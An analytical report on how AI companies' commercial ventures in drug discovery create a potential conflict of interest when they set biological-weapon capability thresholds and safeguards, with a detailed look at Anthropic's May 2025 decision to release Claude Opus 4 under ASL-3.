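# How AI companies' commercial plans in biology affect the thresholds they set for biological danger

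## Biological capability thresholds and the conflict of interest they raise

A biological capability threshold is the level of ability in biology at which an AI company says a model needs stronger protection against misuse. The worry is that a model good enough to help a scientist develop a vaccine could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable general-purpose AI models, each set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a new model has reached one. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell models to drug makers, and Google DeepMind has a sister company that develops drugs. Stronger protection usually means refusing or restricting some biological work, including work that drug makers would pay for.

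Companies set these thresholds in safety frameworks, the published policies that explain how they test models for severe risks and what they do if they find them. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, over half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many of the frameworks' measures are voluntary, although laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require companies to have a framework. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification.

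### From threshold to safeguard

Most frameworks rest on a promise that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out this kind of promise in general form. A company makes the promise early to avoid deciding which protections are needed only once a finished product is ready to sell.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a threshold called CBRN-3 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it if it had "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The policy then required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards against customers misusing the model and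 against criminals, terrorists or other non-state attackers stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, keeps a threshold for people with basic backgrounds in similar words.

The company itself determines whether a particular model has reached the threshold. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's staff had to map the most likely routes to harm and test a version of the model without its safety training. They also had to allow for the extra performance that a realistic attacker could get out of the model, and forecast how much better it might do before the next round of tests. If Anthropic could not show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, it had to act as though the model had reached it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on that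 basis in May 2025, before it had confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers reported in 2025 that a model had set off an early warning or that they could not rule out a crossed threshold.

### Uplift, and who receives it

CBRN-3 is meant to measure uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they could get from other sources. A model that only recites a textbook provides no uplift, because people can already read the textbook. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans,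 and the groups with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes.

Turning a good written plan into a weapon takes laboratory work, which depends on tacit knowledge that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down, such as what a reaction looks like when it is ready. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot found no sign of uplift, but it had only eight participants and used basic procedures, and even the participants with only internet access did surprisingly well. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that high scores on biology tests don't show whether a beginner can get expert-level help from a model and use it throughout a long, complicated task. A company has to make a yes-or-no determination from this sort of evidence, which reasonable people could interpret differently.

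It also matters who receives the help. Uplift to novices increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, while uplift to experts has more effect on what a capable group could achieve. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a separate, higher threshold for expert uplift, CBRN-4, which concerned state weapons programmes with expert teams and gave the design of novel weapons as an example. The line between novices and experts is not clear-cut. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) counted two groups as biology novices, one with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and the other with scientific or technical training and the ability to program in Python. Only the second group looks much like the people described in CBRN-3.

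The distinction between novices and experts also matters commercially. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that, for the general public, the company trains its models to give high-level insight but withhold the detail a novice would need, including step-by-step instructions and help with failed experiments. Working scientists, including those at drug companies, want that detail too, so a safeguard aimed at novices can make the product worse for professionals unless the company can tell the two groups apart.

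### Why biology is dual-use

Biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or work can serve both medicine and harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Someone who read only the laboratory steps might well think either project was meant to cause harm.

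An automated safeguard is often in roughly that reader's position. Companies enforce their restrictions partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and flag those in a restricted area. Anthropic may then use a fallback, handing the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A classifier can flag harmless requests (false positives) and miss harmful ones (false negatives). For a classifier of a given quality, widening the restricted area to catch more harmful requests also flags more legitimate work. Better classifiers ease this trade-off but don't remove it, because people who intend harm can disguise their requests as ordinary research. Paying customers notice false positives within minutes and complain, whereas a false negative may go unnoticed, and if it leads to a catastrophe, most of the harm falls on the public.

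### Conflict of interest as a description of a situation

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades, and its terms apply fairly well here. Dennis Thompson of Harvard University defined conflict of interest in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. Thompson (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, restated it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted a slightly different version in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a *risk* of undue influence. The second definition suits AI companies better because it is disputed whether revenue does tend to unduly influence their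 judgment.

On either definition, saying that someone has a conflict of interest describes their situation and does not accuse them of misconduct. The committee said that the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anyone, and that most secondary interests are legitimate within limits. A surgeon may want to earn a good living, for example, but it is a problem if the fee weighs more than it should in the decision to operate. The committee also explained why rules on conflicts of interest apply without proof of bad motives. Outsiders can rarely establish why somebody made a decision, the motives of institutions are usually even harder to determine than those of individuals, and many decisions are close calls that could plausibly be justified either way.

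Unlike doctors, AI companies have no professional oath to put the public first, but a safety framework partly fills this gap. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. That commitment makes public safety the primary interest in the decisions it covers, and revenue secondary. The policy also gives a small example of the proper order. If several temporary safeguards all met the safety criteria, Anthropic would then weigh commercial considerations and choose the one that changed the customer's experience least.

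The committee judged the severity of a conflict by the likelihood of undue influence and the harm that could follow. Likelihood grows with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the decision maker's discretion. Harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and how accountable the decision maker is to others. Several of these factors make the conflict more serious when a company sets a biological threshold. The harm could be worldwide, the company has wide discretion, and in many cases it is accountable mainly to itself.

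### Four places where revenue could enter

Whether a model meets the threshold depends first on how the threshold is worded. Words such as "significantly" and "basic" have no fixed measure, and even a conjunction can change which models are covered. The threshold in the 2025 policy was helping people create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them. In the same month, a footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described it as help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Read literally, the footnote would cover a model that helped with any one of these stages, while the policy would cover only a model that helped people both acquire weapons and deploy them. Nothing indicates that the difference affected any decision, but it shows how a small change in wording could change whether a model meets the threshold.

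Revenue could also affect the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even if the threshold's wording never changes. Someone has to choose the tests and decide how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities and how much doubt is tolerable. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision. They had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, before going ahead.

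Once a company judges that a model has crossed a threshold, it still has to decide which subjects the safeguards cover and how readily they trigger. The safeguards can be much narrower than the threshold. CBRN-3 covered four classes of weapon, but the ASL-3 classifiers at first dealt only with biological ones, and Anthropic designed them to block a narrow range of harmful information. Safeguards can also be very broad, as when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology blocked. It later reopened part of it, although the model had not become less capable.

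Finally, companies can exempt certain customers through trusted access, which means vetting them and giving them a model with fewer restrictions than the public gets. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed this only where other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. The arrangement has a good safety case, because a known laboratory with a record of compliance poses less risk than an anonymous account. It is also where safety decisions are most closely tied to sales, since the organisations Anthropic could exempt in 2025 were ones with which it already had an established relationship.

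### Telling commercial influence from other causes

Outsiders mostly can't see a company's motives, so the evidence has to come from what the company did and when. Commercial influence is more plausible if a company loosens a rule shortly after announcing a biology product than if it loosened the rule a year before anyone planned the product. But dates are only a rough guide, because companies plan products in private long before they announce them.

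Loosening a rule fits a commercial motive more easily than tightening it does, but tightening can also have a commercial benefit. A strict block on biology can let a company release a model sooner to all its other customers, as Anthropic acknowledged in the case of Fable 5.

One can also ask whether the company published evidence for its stated reason. A test result that outsiders can examine is stronger evidence than a statement that the company learned from experience. Some secrecy is reasonable. In 2025, for example, Anthropic withheld details of the attacks it was most worried about so as not to encourage them. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company that withholds evidence has a good reason for secrecy or a weak case.

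A decision by executives who also answer for sales deserves less weight than one that an independent reviewer could have blocked. The last test is how much revenue the company gave up. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has at many points sacrificed revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Such a general statement is hard to check. A delayed launch or a product that customers could not use for months is better evidence, particularly if someone can estimate the lost revenue.

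A case that looks bad on all five tests may still have another explanation, most obviously new evidence. Anthropic noted that a 2023 experiment, similar in design to its own planning trials, had found no statistically significant benefit from AI, so a company that became stricter between 2023 and 2025 could have been responding to newer results. Evidence can also come from actual use. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that Anthropic had blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported work on biological weapons.

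Governments can press companies to raise or lower their thresholds, through legislation or through officials who test models before release and know things about hostile states that companies do not.

Competition is harder to separate from revenue as a motive. Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It gives this as its reason for no longer committing unilaterally to everything it recommends for the industry. The argument may be correct, but Anthropic would also lose customers by stopping. Even where competition did drive a decision, the business at risk might have been in software rather than drug research.

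Medical benefit is the hardest rival explanation to separate from commercial interest. The Institute of Medicine committee distinguished a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two equally important duties conflict. A company that relaxes a safeguard because it believes patients will get a treatment sooner may be weighing one public good against another, rather than acting for money. In drug research, though, the money and the medical benefit usually come from the same product and the same customers, so a company sincerely trying to help patients could make the same decision it would have made for profit.

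## How Anthropic and OpenAI earn, or hope to earn, money from biology

In October 2025 Anthropic was mostly selling drug companies a general assistant, which their scientists used to summarise papers and write code. A year later it also had specialised software for biologists, a laboratory and two drug programmes of its own. OpenAI sells similar tools to biotechnology companies and has talked about sharing in the value of what customers discover with them. Both companies still earn most of their money from other work, but they expect to earn a good deal from biology, and expected income can also influence a company's decisions.

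### Anthropic's products for drug makers

Anthropic announced its first product for the life sciences in October 2025 in *Claude for Life Sciences*, and said it aimed to support all of drug development, "from early discovery through to translation and commercialization". The product connects Claude to tools that biologists already use, such as Benchling, where laboratories record their experiments, and PubMed, a database of medical papers. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told CNBC at the time that the company wanted a sizeable share of the world's life science work to run on Claude, as already happened with coding. The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* repeats the remark.

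AstraZeneca, Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and Genmab were early customers, according to the trade publication PharmaVoice. Anthropic later extended the product to running clinical trials and dealing with regulators. This work is valuable to drug companies and rarely involves anything a biological safeguard would block.

Claude Science, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, goes further into the research itself. According to MedCity News, a scientist can give it a single instruction, such as to screen for a promising drug compound, and it carries out the analysis, runs the computing tasks and returns the results. Novo Nordisk adopted it in September as part of a plan to become "the world's most AI-driven healthcare company" (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*). Safeguards probably affect this product more than a chatbot, because a scientist can rephrase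 a question if a classifier flags a chatbot's answer, but a flag on one step of a long automated job may stop the whole job.

### A laboratory and drugs of its own

Anthropic also announced in June that it would start drug programmes in diseases that the pharmaceutical industry considers unprofitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. It had already bought Coefficient Bio, a protein-design startup with fewer than ten people. Media reports put the price at about $400 million in stock. Anthropic confirmed the purchase but would not comment on the price.

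In September Kauderer-Abrams confirmed to Reuters that Anthropic had built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area (*Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*, 2026, reprinted by Ya Libnan). He said life sciences was already one of Anthropic's biggest areas of investment by headcount and resources. A spokesperson later said the laboratory was not for drug discovery specifically and declined to elaborate, so it is unclear how much of it serves the drug business.

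*Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published on 27 October, is the fullest account of the company's plans. It names six research partners: BigHat Biosciences, Bristol Myers Squibb, Divergence Labs, Enveda, Generate Biomedicines and The Column Group, an investment firm. 龙's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, gives the details of each project.

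Some of the partners used Claude to design molecules. At Divergence Labs, which is working on a treatment for food allergies, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month with little human help. Scientists at Generate Biomedicines used it to redesign the genetic instructions in CAR-T therapy, which engineers a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version, and cells carrying it made about ten times as many of the receptors that recognise a tumour. Other partners used Claude for more clerical work. It checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents for Enveda and found all 11 problems human reviewers had found, plus seven they had missed. Bristol Myers Squibb used it to compare plans for early clinical trials.

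A company could block its models from helping with nearly all advanced biology and still sell the document checking. It could not easily sell the antibody work under such a block, because designing proteins that bind to human cells is much closer to what biological safeguards restrict. Published accounts of the partnerships describe scientific results and hours saved but not fees or royalties, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would profit from a successful drug.

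How Anthropic could earn money from its own drug programmes is simpler, because it owns them. It bought Mithril Medicine in July 2026 for an undisclosed price and announced the purchase in the October post. Mithril had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger, who used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains the science. Mithril's two programmes concern rare inherited diseases in which muscle cells lose their attachment to the tissue around them. Its candidate drug is an antibody that connects the cells to that tissue by binding to both. In a small mouse experiment for one of the diseases, four of eight untreated animals died during the observation period, compared with one in the group on the highest dose. If the results hold up, Anthropic expects to be ready for human trials in late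 2028 at the earliest.

Owning drug programmes also puts Anthropic in competition with some of its customers. Two people familiar with Anthropic's efforts told Reuters that drug companies may worry about the company learning from their work. Anthropic has a commercial reason to reassure them, and one way would be to give them generous access to its best biology models.

### What Anthropic told investors

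Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October 2026 and had gone public by 20 November. It told investors in the prospectus that AI could "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine" and perhaps cure cancer, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*. It also presented life sciences as an important market for advanced AI. 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？*, that nine of the world's ten largest drug companies were Anthropic customers at the end of September and that each had paid at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months.

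Anthropic has not published its revenue from life sciences or said how much it invests in the field. The customer figures show only that the nine companies together pay at least $900,000 a year, and that includes whatever they spend on Claude for coding, sales and other office work. The real total is surely much larger, but Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the filing. At that rate, even if each of the nine companies paid $100 million a year, a thousand times the minimum, they would together provide only about 1.3% of revenue.

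So it is hard to argue that Anthropic depends on drug companies today, and the argument for a strong commercial interest has to rest on growth. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can pay only if revenue keeps rising for years. An employee of XtalPi, a company that also uses AI to develop drugs, told 刘 that leading AI companies need another large market now that coding has become an important source of business. The employee works for a competitor and can't know Anthropic's motives, but the claim fits Kauderer-Abrams's own comparison with coding.

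Anthropic also listed its views on safety among the risks to its business, because they could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned investors that misuse in biology could do even greater harm than the cyberattacks criminals have already carried out with AI. Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

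An AI company has a selfish reason to keep its biological safeguards strong, since a single attack traced to its model could ruin it. This only partly offsets the incentive created by revenue from drug makers. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, while a pandemic could cost the public far more than any company is worth. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore spend too little on preventing one.

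The prospectus also covers a case outside biology in which Anthropic kept a restriction at a high cost. The company refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, because this could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. The case is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up revenue on principle, but weaker evidence about what it will do in biology, where the customers asking for fewer restrictions are trying to cure diseases and Anthropic mostly agrees with their aims.

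### The duty to balance profit and purpose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says Delaware law requires the company to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its specific purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation.

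The duty to balance these interests lets directors put safety ahead of profit without breaching their duty to shareholders, which directors of an ordinary company might worry about. But the law does not specify how much weight each interest deserves, and it generally protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal stake in it. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public who thinks the company has set a biological threshold too high cannot sue under it.

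A director could cite the stated purpose, humanity's long-term benefit, to argue for stricter biological safeguards or for looser ones that speed up cures. Anthropic's safety framework is more specific about catastrophic risk, but the company can rewrite it and has done so.

How Anthropic balances profit against its commitment to put humanity first depends largely on who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*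 (2026), ABC News expects the pressure to deliver profits as a listed company to test that commitment.

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Anthropic's board before the drug programmes began. Under the 2025 policy, executives had to share their threshold decisions with the board. Unlike most people in AI, Narasimhan knows a great deal about working under strict safety rules. He also runs a company that stands to gain from better biology models.

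### OpenAI's customers and its ideas about pricing

According to PharmaVoice, OpenAI's customers in biology include Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher. It sells them GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research. On 20 October 2026, a week before Anthropic's post, OpenAI announced that it was buying Orchestra Bio. The startup's software coordinates complicated drug projects, for example by tracking experiments and working out how a manufacturing delay would affect a clinical trial. 刘 describes OpenAI as mainly a supplier of general models and research tools, in contrast to companies that develop drugs themselves.

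OpenAI has been more open than Anthropic about wanting a share of the value its models help create. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote in a company blog post in January 2026 that new ways of charging would emerge as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery. She mentioned licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and outcome-based pricing, which would all give OpenAI such a share. She announced no contract or price in the post.

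Such an arrangement would change what OpenAI is paid for. Under a subscription, a drug company pays the same amount whether or not the model helps it find a drug. Under outcome-based pricing, it might pay a small fee at first and more when a molecule reaches human trials. With a royalty, OpenAI would receive part of a drug's sales. A 2% royalty would bring in $20 million a year from a drug that sells $1 billion a year, and nothing from a drug that failed. OpenAI would then have a financial reason to care whether its safeguards slowed a particular project.

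### Which income depends most on unrestricted biology

The table ranks five kinds of income, from least to most dependent on the company letting its models work freely in biology.

| Kind of income | Example | What a strict block on biology would cost the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General subscriptions | A drug company's programmers and sales staff using Claude | Very little, since most users never ask about advanced biology |
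| Specialised products | Claude Science, GPT-Rosalind | Customers who find that the product refuses their main task |
| Research partnerships | Antibody design with Divergence Labs | A failed project, and a close relationship with the partner |
| A share in a drug | The royalties or outcome-based fees that OpenAI has considered | Future income from a particular discovery |
| Ownership of a drug programme | Anthropic's two muscular dystrophy programmes | The programme itself, with everything invested in it |

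This ranking is a judgment, and some cases don't fit it. Enveda's document checking, for example, is a partnership but could continue under almost any safeguard. Partnerships rank above specialised products mainly because the company's scientists work with the partner for months, and long, close relationships make undue influence more likely.

Ownership is also less straightforward than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. Anthropic can give its own scientists an unrestricted model while blocking everybody else, so its drug programmes don't require it to loosen the rules for the public. In principle, they could give it a reason to tighten them, because a company that develops drugs gains an advantage if its competitors have to use a weaker model. Specialised products push more directly towards looser rules for outsiders, because their income comes from many customers, who can all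 complain about the same refusal or switch suppliers.

Trusted access weakens the link between a company's danger thresholds and every kind of income in the lower part of the table. If a company can check who its customers are, as Anthropic does in its Life Sciences Verification Program, it can serve drug makers without changing what the public gets. The company then faces commercial pressure over which customers it approves and how closely it monitors them afterwards.

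The income most closely tied to biology is also the furthest away. General subscriptions bring in money now, but Anthropic's drug programmes will cost money for years and may never earn any. Most drugs fail in human trials. Deloitte, a consultancy cited in the article by 刘, found that large drug companies spent an average of $2.67 billion in 2025 to bring one drug from discovery to market. Their expected annual return was 7%, or 2.9% without the new drugs for obesity and diabetes. Given those figures, a company interested only in profit would have little reason to start developing drugs for rare childhood diseases.

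Anthropic might think that AI will make drug development faster and more likely to succeed. Narasimhan has said that new models could cut development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better predictions of safety could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%. Since most of the money in drug development goes on failures, doubling the success rate could nearly halve the cost of each approved drug. A drug programme can also benefit Anthropic without making a profit, if it persuades other drug companies that Claude works.

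### The case that medical benefit comes first

Anthropic says medicine is the main reason to build powerful AI. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that the company sees the life sciences as "by far" the biggest opportunity to benefit the world, and that this motivates everything its life sciences team does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that AI could compress many decades of progress in biology into a few years. Amodei also has a personal reason, as his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived.

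The essay came out a year before Claude for Life Sciences, so Amodei was making the medical argument before Anthropic had a product to sell with it. Some of the company's choices also support the argument. Anthropic picked diseases that drug companies had passed over because they offered little profit. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that the company also works with non-profit research institutes.

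OpenAI makes a more economic case in a paper on AI and medicine. It cites Eroom's Law, the observation that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has fallen for decades, even as the science has improved. If AI can reverse that trend, restricting it in biology means more people die who could have been saved by new drugs, and that number grows as the models get better.

Public image may be a third motive, besides money and medicine. *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the companies' health projects as a way to repair their image while people blame AI for higher electricity bills. One of Reuters' sources described a similar wish at Anthropic to make progress against disease before staff and the public lose faith that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A cure would help preserve that faith even if it never made a profit,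 so a company could feel pressure to loosen its biological safeguards even while biology brings in almost no revenue.

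## Claude Opus 4, May 2025: stricter safeguards before the threshold was confirmed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first of its models to have them. It had not established that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The test results were mixed, and the company decided that they left too much doubt to rely on its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic could have argued that the same results justified staying at ASL-2, and it counts in the company's favour that it didn't. But it also designed the new safeguards to affect as few customers as possible, so the decision is weaker evidence of what it would do if safety were expensive.

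### A decision made before the tests

Anthropic began to expect that it would need ASL-3 when it tested its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It judged that model far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to need only ASL-2 safeguards, but saw some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. After that launch, Anthropic decided to put the stricter safeguards on its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before its policy required them, and it expected their first version to need a lot of correction.

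Because Anthropic made this decision early, it did not have to choose between delaying a finished product and declaring it safe. For the same reason, the test results for Opus 4 cannot fully explain why Anthropic applied ASL-3 to the model.

Anthropic still made a formal determination, described in its *System Card* (2025), the company's report on how it tested the model. One team tested several versions of Opus 4 from different stages of training and compiled all the scores. A second team criticised the first team's report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision, with advice from outside experts. Anthropic had revised the policy governing that decision in March and again eight days before the launch.

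### "Has crossed" and "cannot be ruled out"

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out tests and rule-in tests. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, the company can be confident that the model lacks an ability it would need to be dangerous. Doing well proves much less, because a real attack could be far harder than the test. A rule-in test is supposed to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Such tests are harder to run and usually involve trials with people. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, so a strong model was likely to be neither cleared nor shown to be dangerous.

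Anthropic summarised its policy as requiring stricter safeguards unless it had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. So the policy effectively required ASL-3 for Opus 4, although Anthropic described it as a precaution that the policy allowed. Anthropic's discretion was mainly in deciding how much doubt about a model's position relative to the threshold was enough to require the safeguards.

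Perrigo's *TIME* article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, who did not claim to know that the model was risky but said "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

No number defines "close enough". A cautious company can find some doubt about almost any capable model, and a company in a hurry can dismiss that doubt as negligible. A finding that a model's crossing the threshold "cannot be ruled out" is also easier to reverse than a finding that it "has crossed". Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

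### The planning trial

In the most important test, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without Claude's help. Each group had 8 to 10 participants, and Deloitte graded the plans. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average, and the group that also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided the second score by the first and reported an uplift of 2.53 times. The group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released on the same day, scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times.

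Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, so Anthropic could have used it to argue for ASL-2. Instead, it decided that the result was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

That was sensible, given how imprecise the figure is. Anthropic gave a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points for each group. At the extremes of both margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times. This calculation is crude, since the two groups are unlikely to be at opposite extremes at once, but it shows that the difference between 2.53 and 2.8 means little with so few people.

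Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, point out that the upper limit, five times the internet group's 25%, would be a score of 125%. A model could also reach the worrying level with a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it would have required a score of 105%. Unless the marking scheme allowed scores above 100%, no model could have reached the worrying level in this trial, however much it helped. Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme or explain where the limits came from. It may have had good reasons to keep the scheme secret, but Ho and Berg doubt that secrecy about dangerous information explains all the gaps, such as the missing range of possible scores.

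All the participants, including those with Opus 4, made critical errors, so the trial does not show that any of them could have carried out their plan.

Few other companies were publishing anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven AI companies, listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

### Red-teaming and tests of the model alone

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days red-teaming the models, posing as attackers to see how much help they could get. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but that it also kept making critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding. Anthropic had set no pass mark for this exercise and instead asked the specialists for a detailed judgment on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 would meaningfully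 increase the risk. Experts can notice dangers that a fixed test misses, but outsiders can't check their judgment without seeing the conversations.

In the remaining tests the model worked alone, without a human beginner. The table gives the main results, with the planning trial for comparison.

| Test | Level Anthropic had set | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times acceptable, 5 times or more worrying | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
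| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | As good as experts or better on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Multiple-choice virology test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

Opus 4 passed the upper limit on one of the virology tasks, which was the strongest single sign that it had crossed the threshold. But the scores on these tasks allow for five attempts, and a beginner might not be able to tell which attempt was right. Anthropic raised the same difficulty about another of its biology tests.

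On the knowledge questions, by contrast, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. The multiple-choice test could no longer help to clear a model, because all the models beat the experts' average, including Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2. The company clearly did not treat every crossed limit as decisive. It weighed the tests together, which is reasonable when each is flawed but makes the result harder to predict from the scores.

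The decision on Sonnet 4 shows that Anthropic's judgment could also lead to lighter safeguards. Both of the model's virology scores fell between 50% and 80%, where Anthropic's own rule called for further evaluation. Anthropic noted that the scores were below the level that would rule in ASL-3, and kept the model on ASL-2. Other evidence supported this decision, since uplift in the planning trial was well under 2.8 times and Deloitte found the model about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. However, the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

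Anthropic may well have been right not to apply the stricter safeguards to Sonnet 4. The decision was also commercially convenient, because customers who found Opus 4 too restrictive could switch to a fairly capable model without the new classifiers. Nothing indicates that this influenced the decision.

### Laboratory evidence after the launch

Opus 4 was later used in a much better test of practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with their classifiers turned off. Anthropic helped pay for the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

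Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI got further through the procedures on average, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the models often gave them wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

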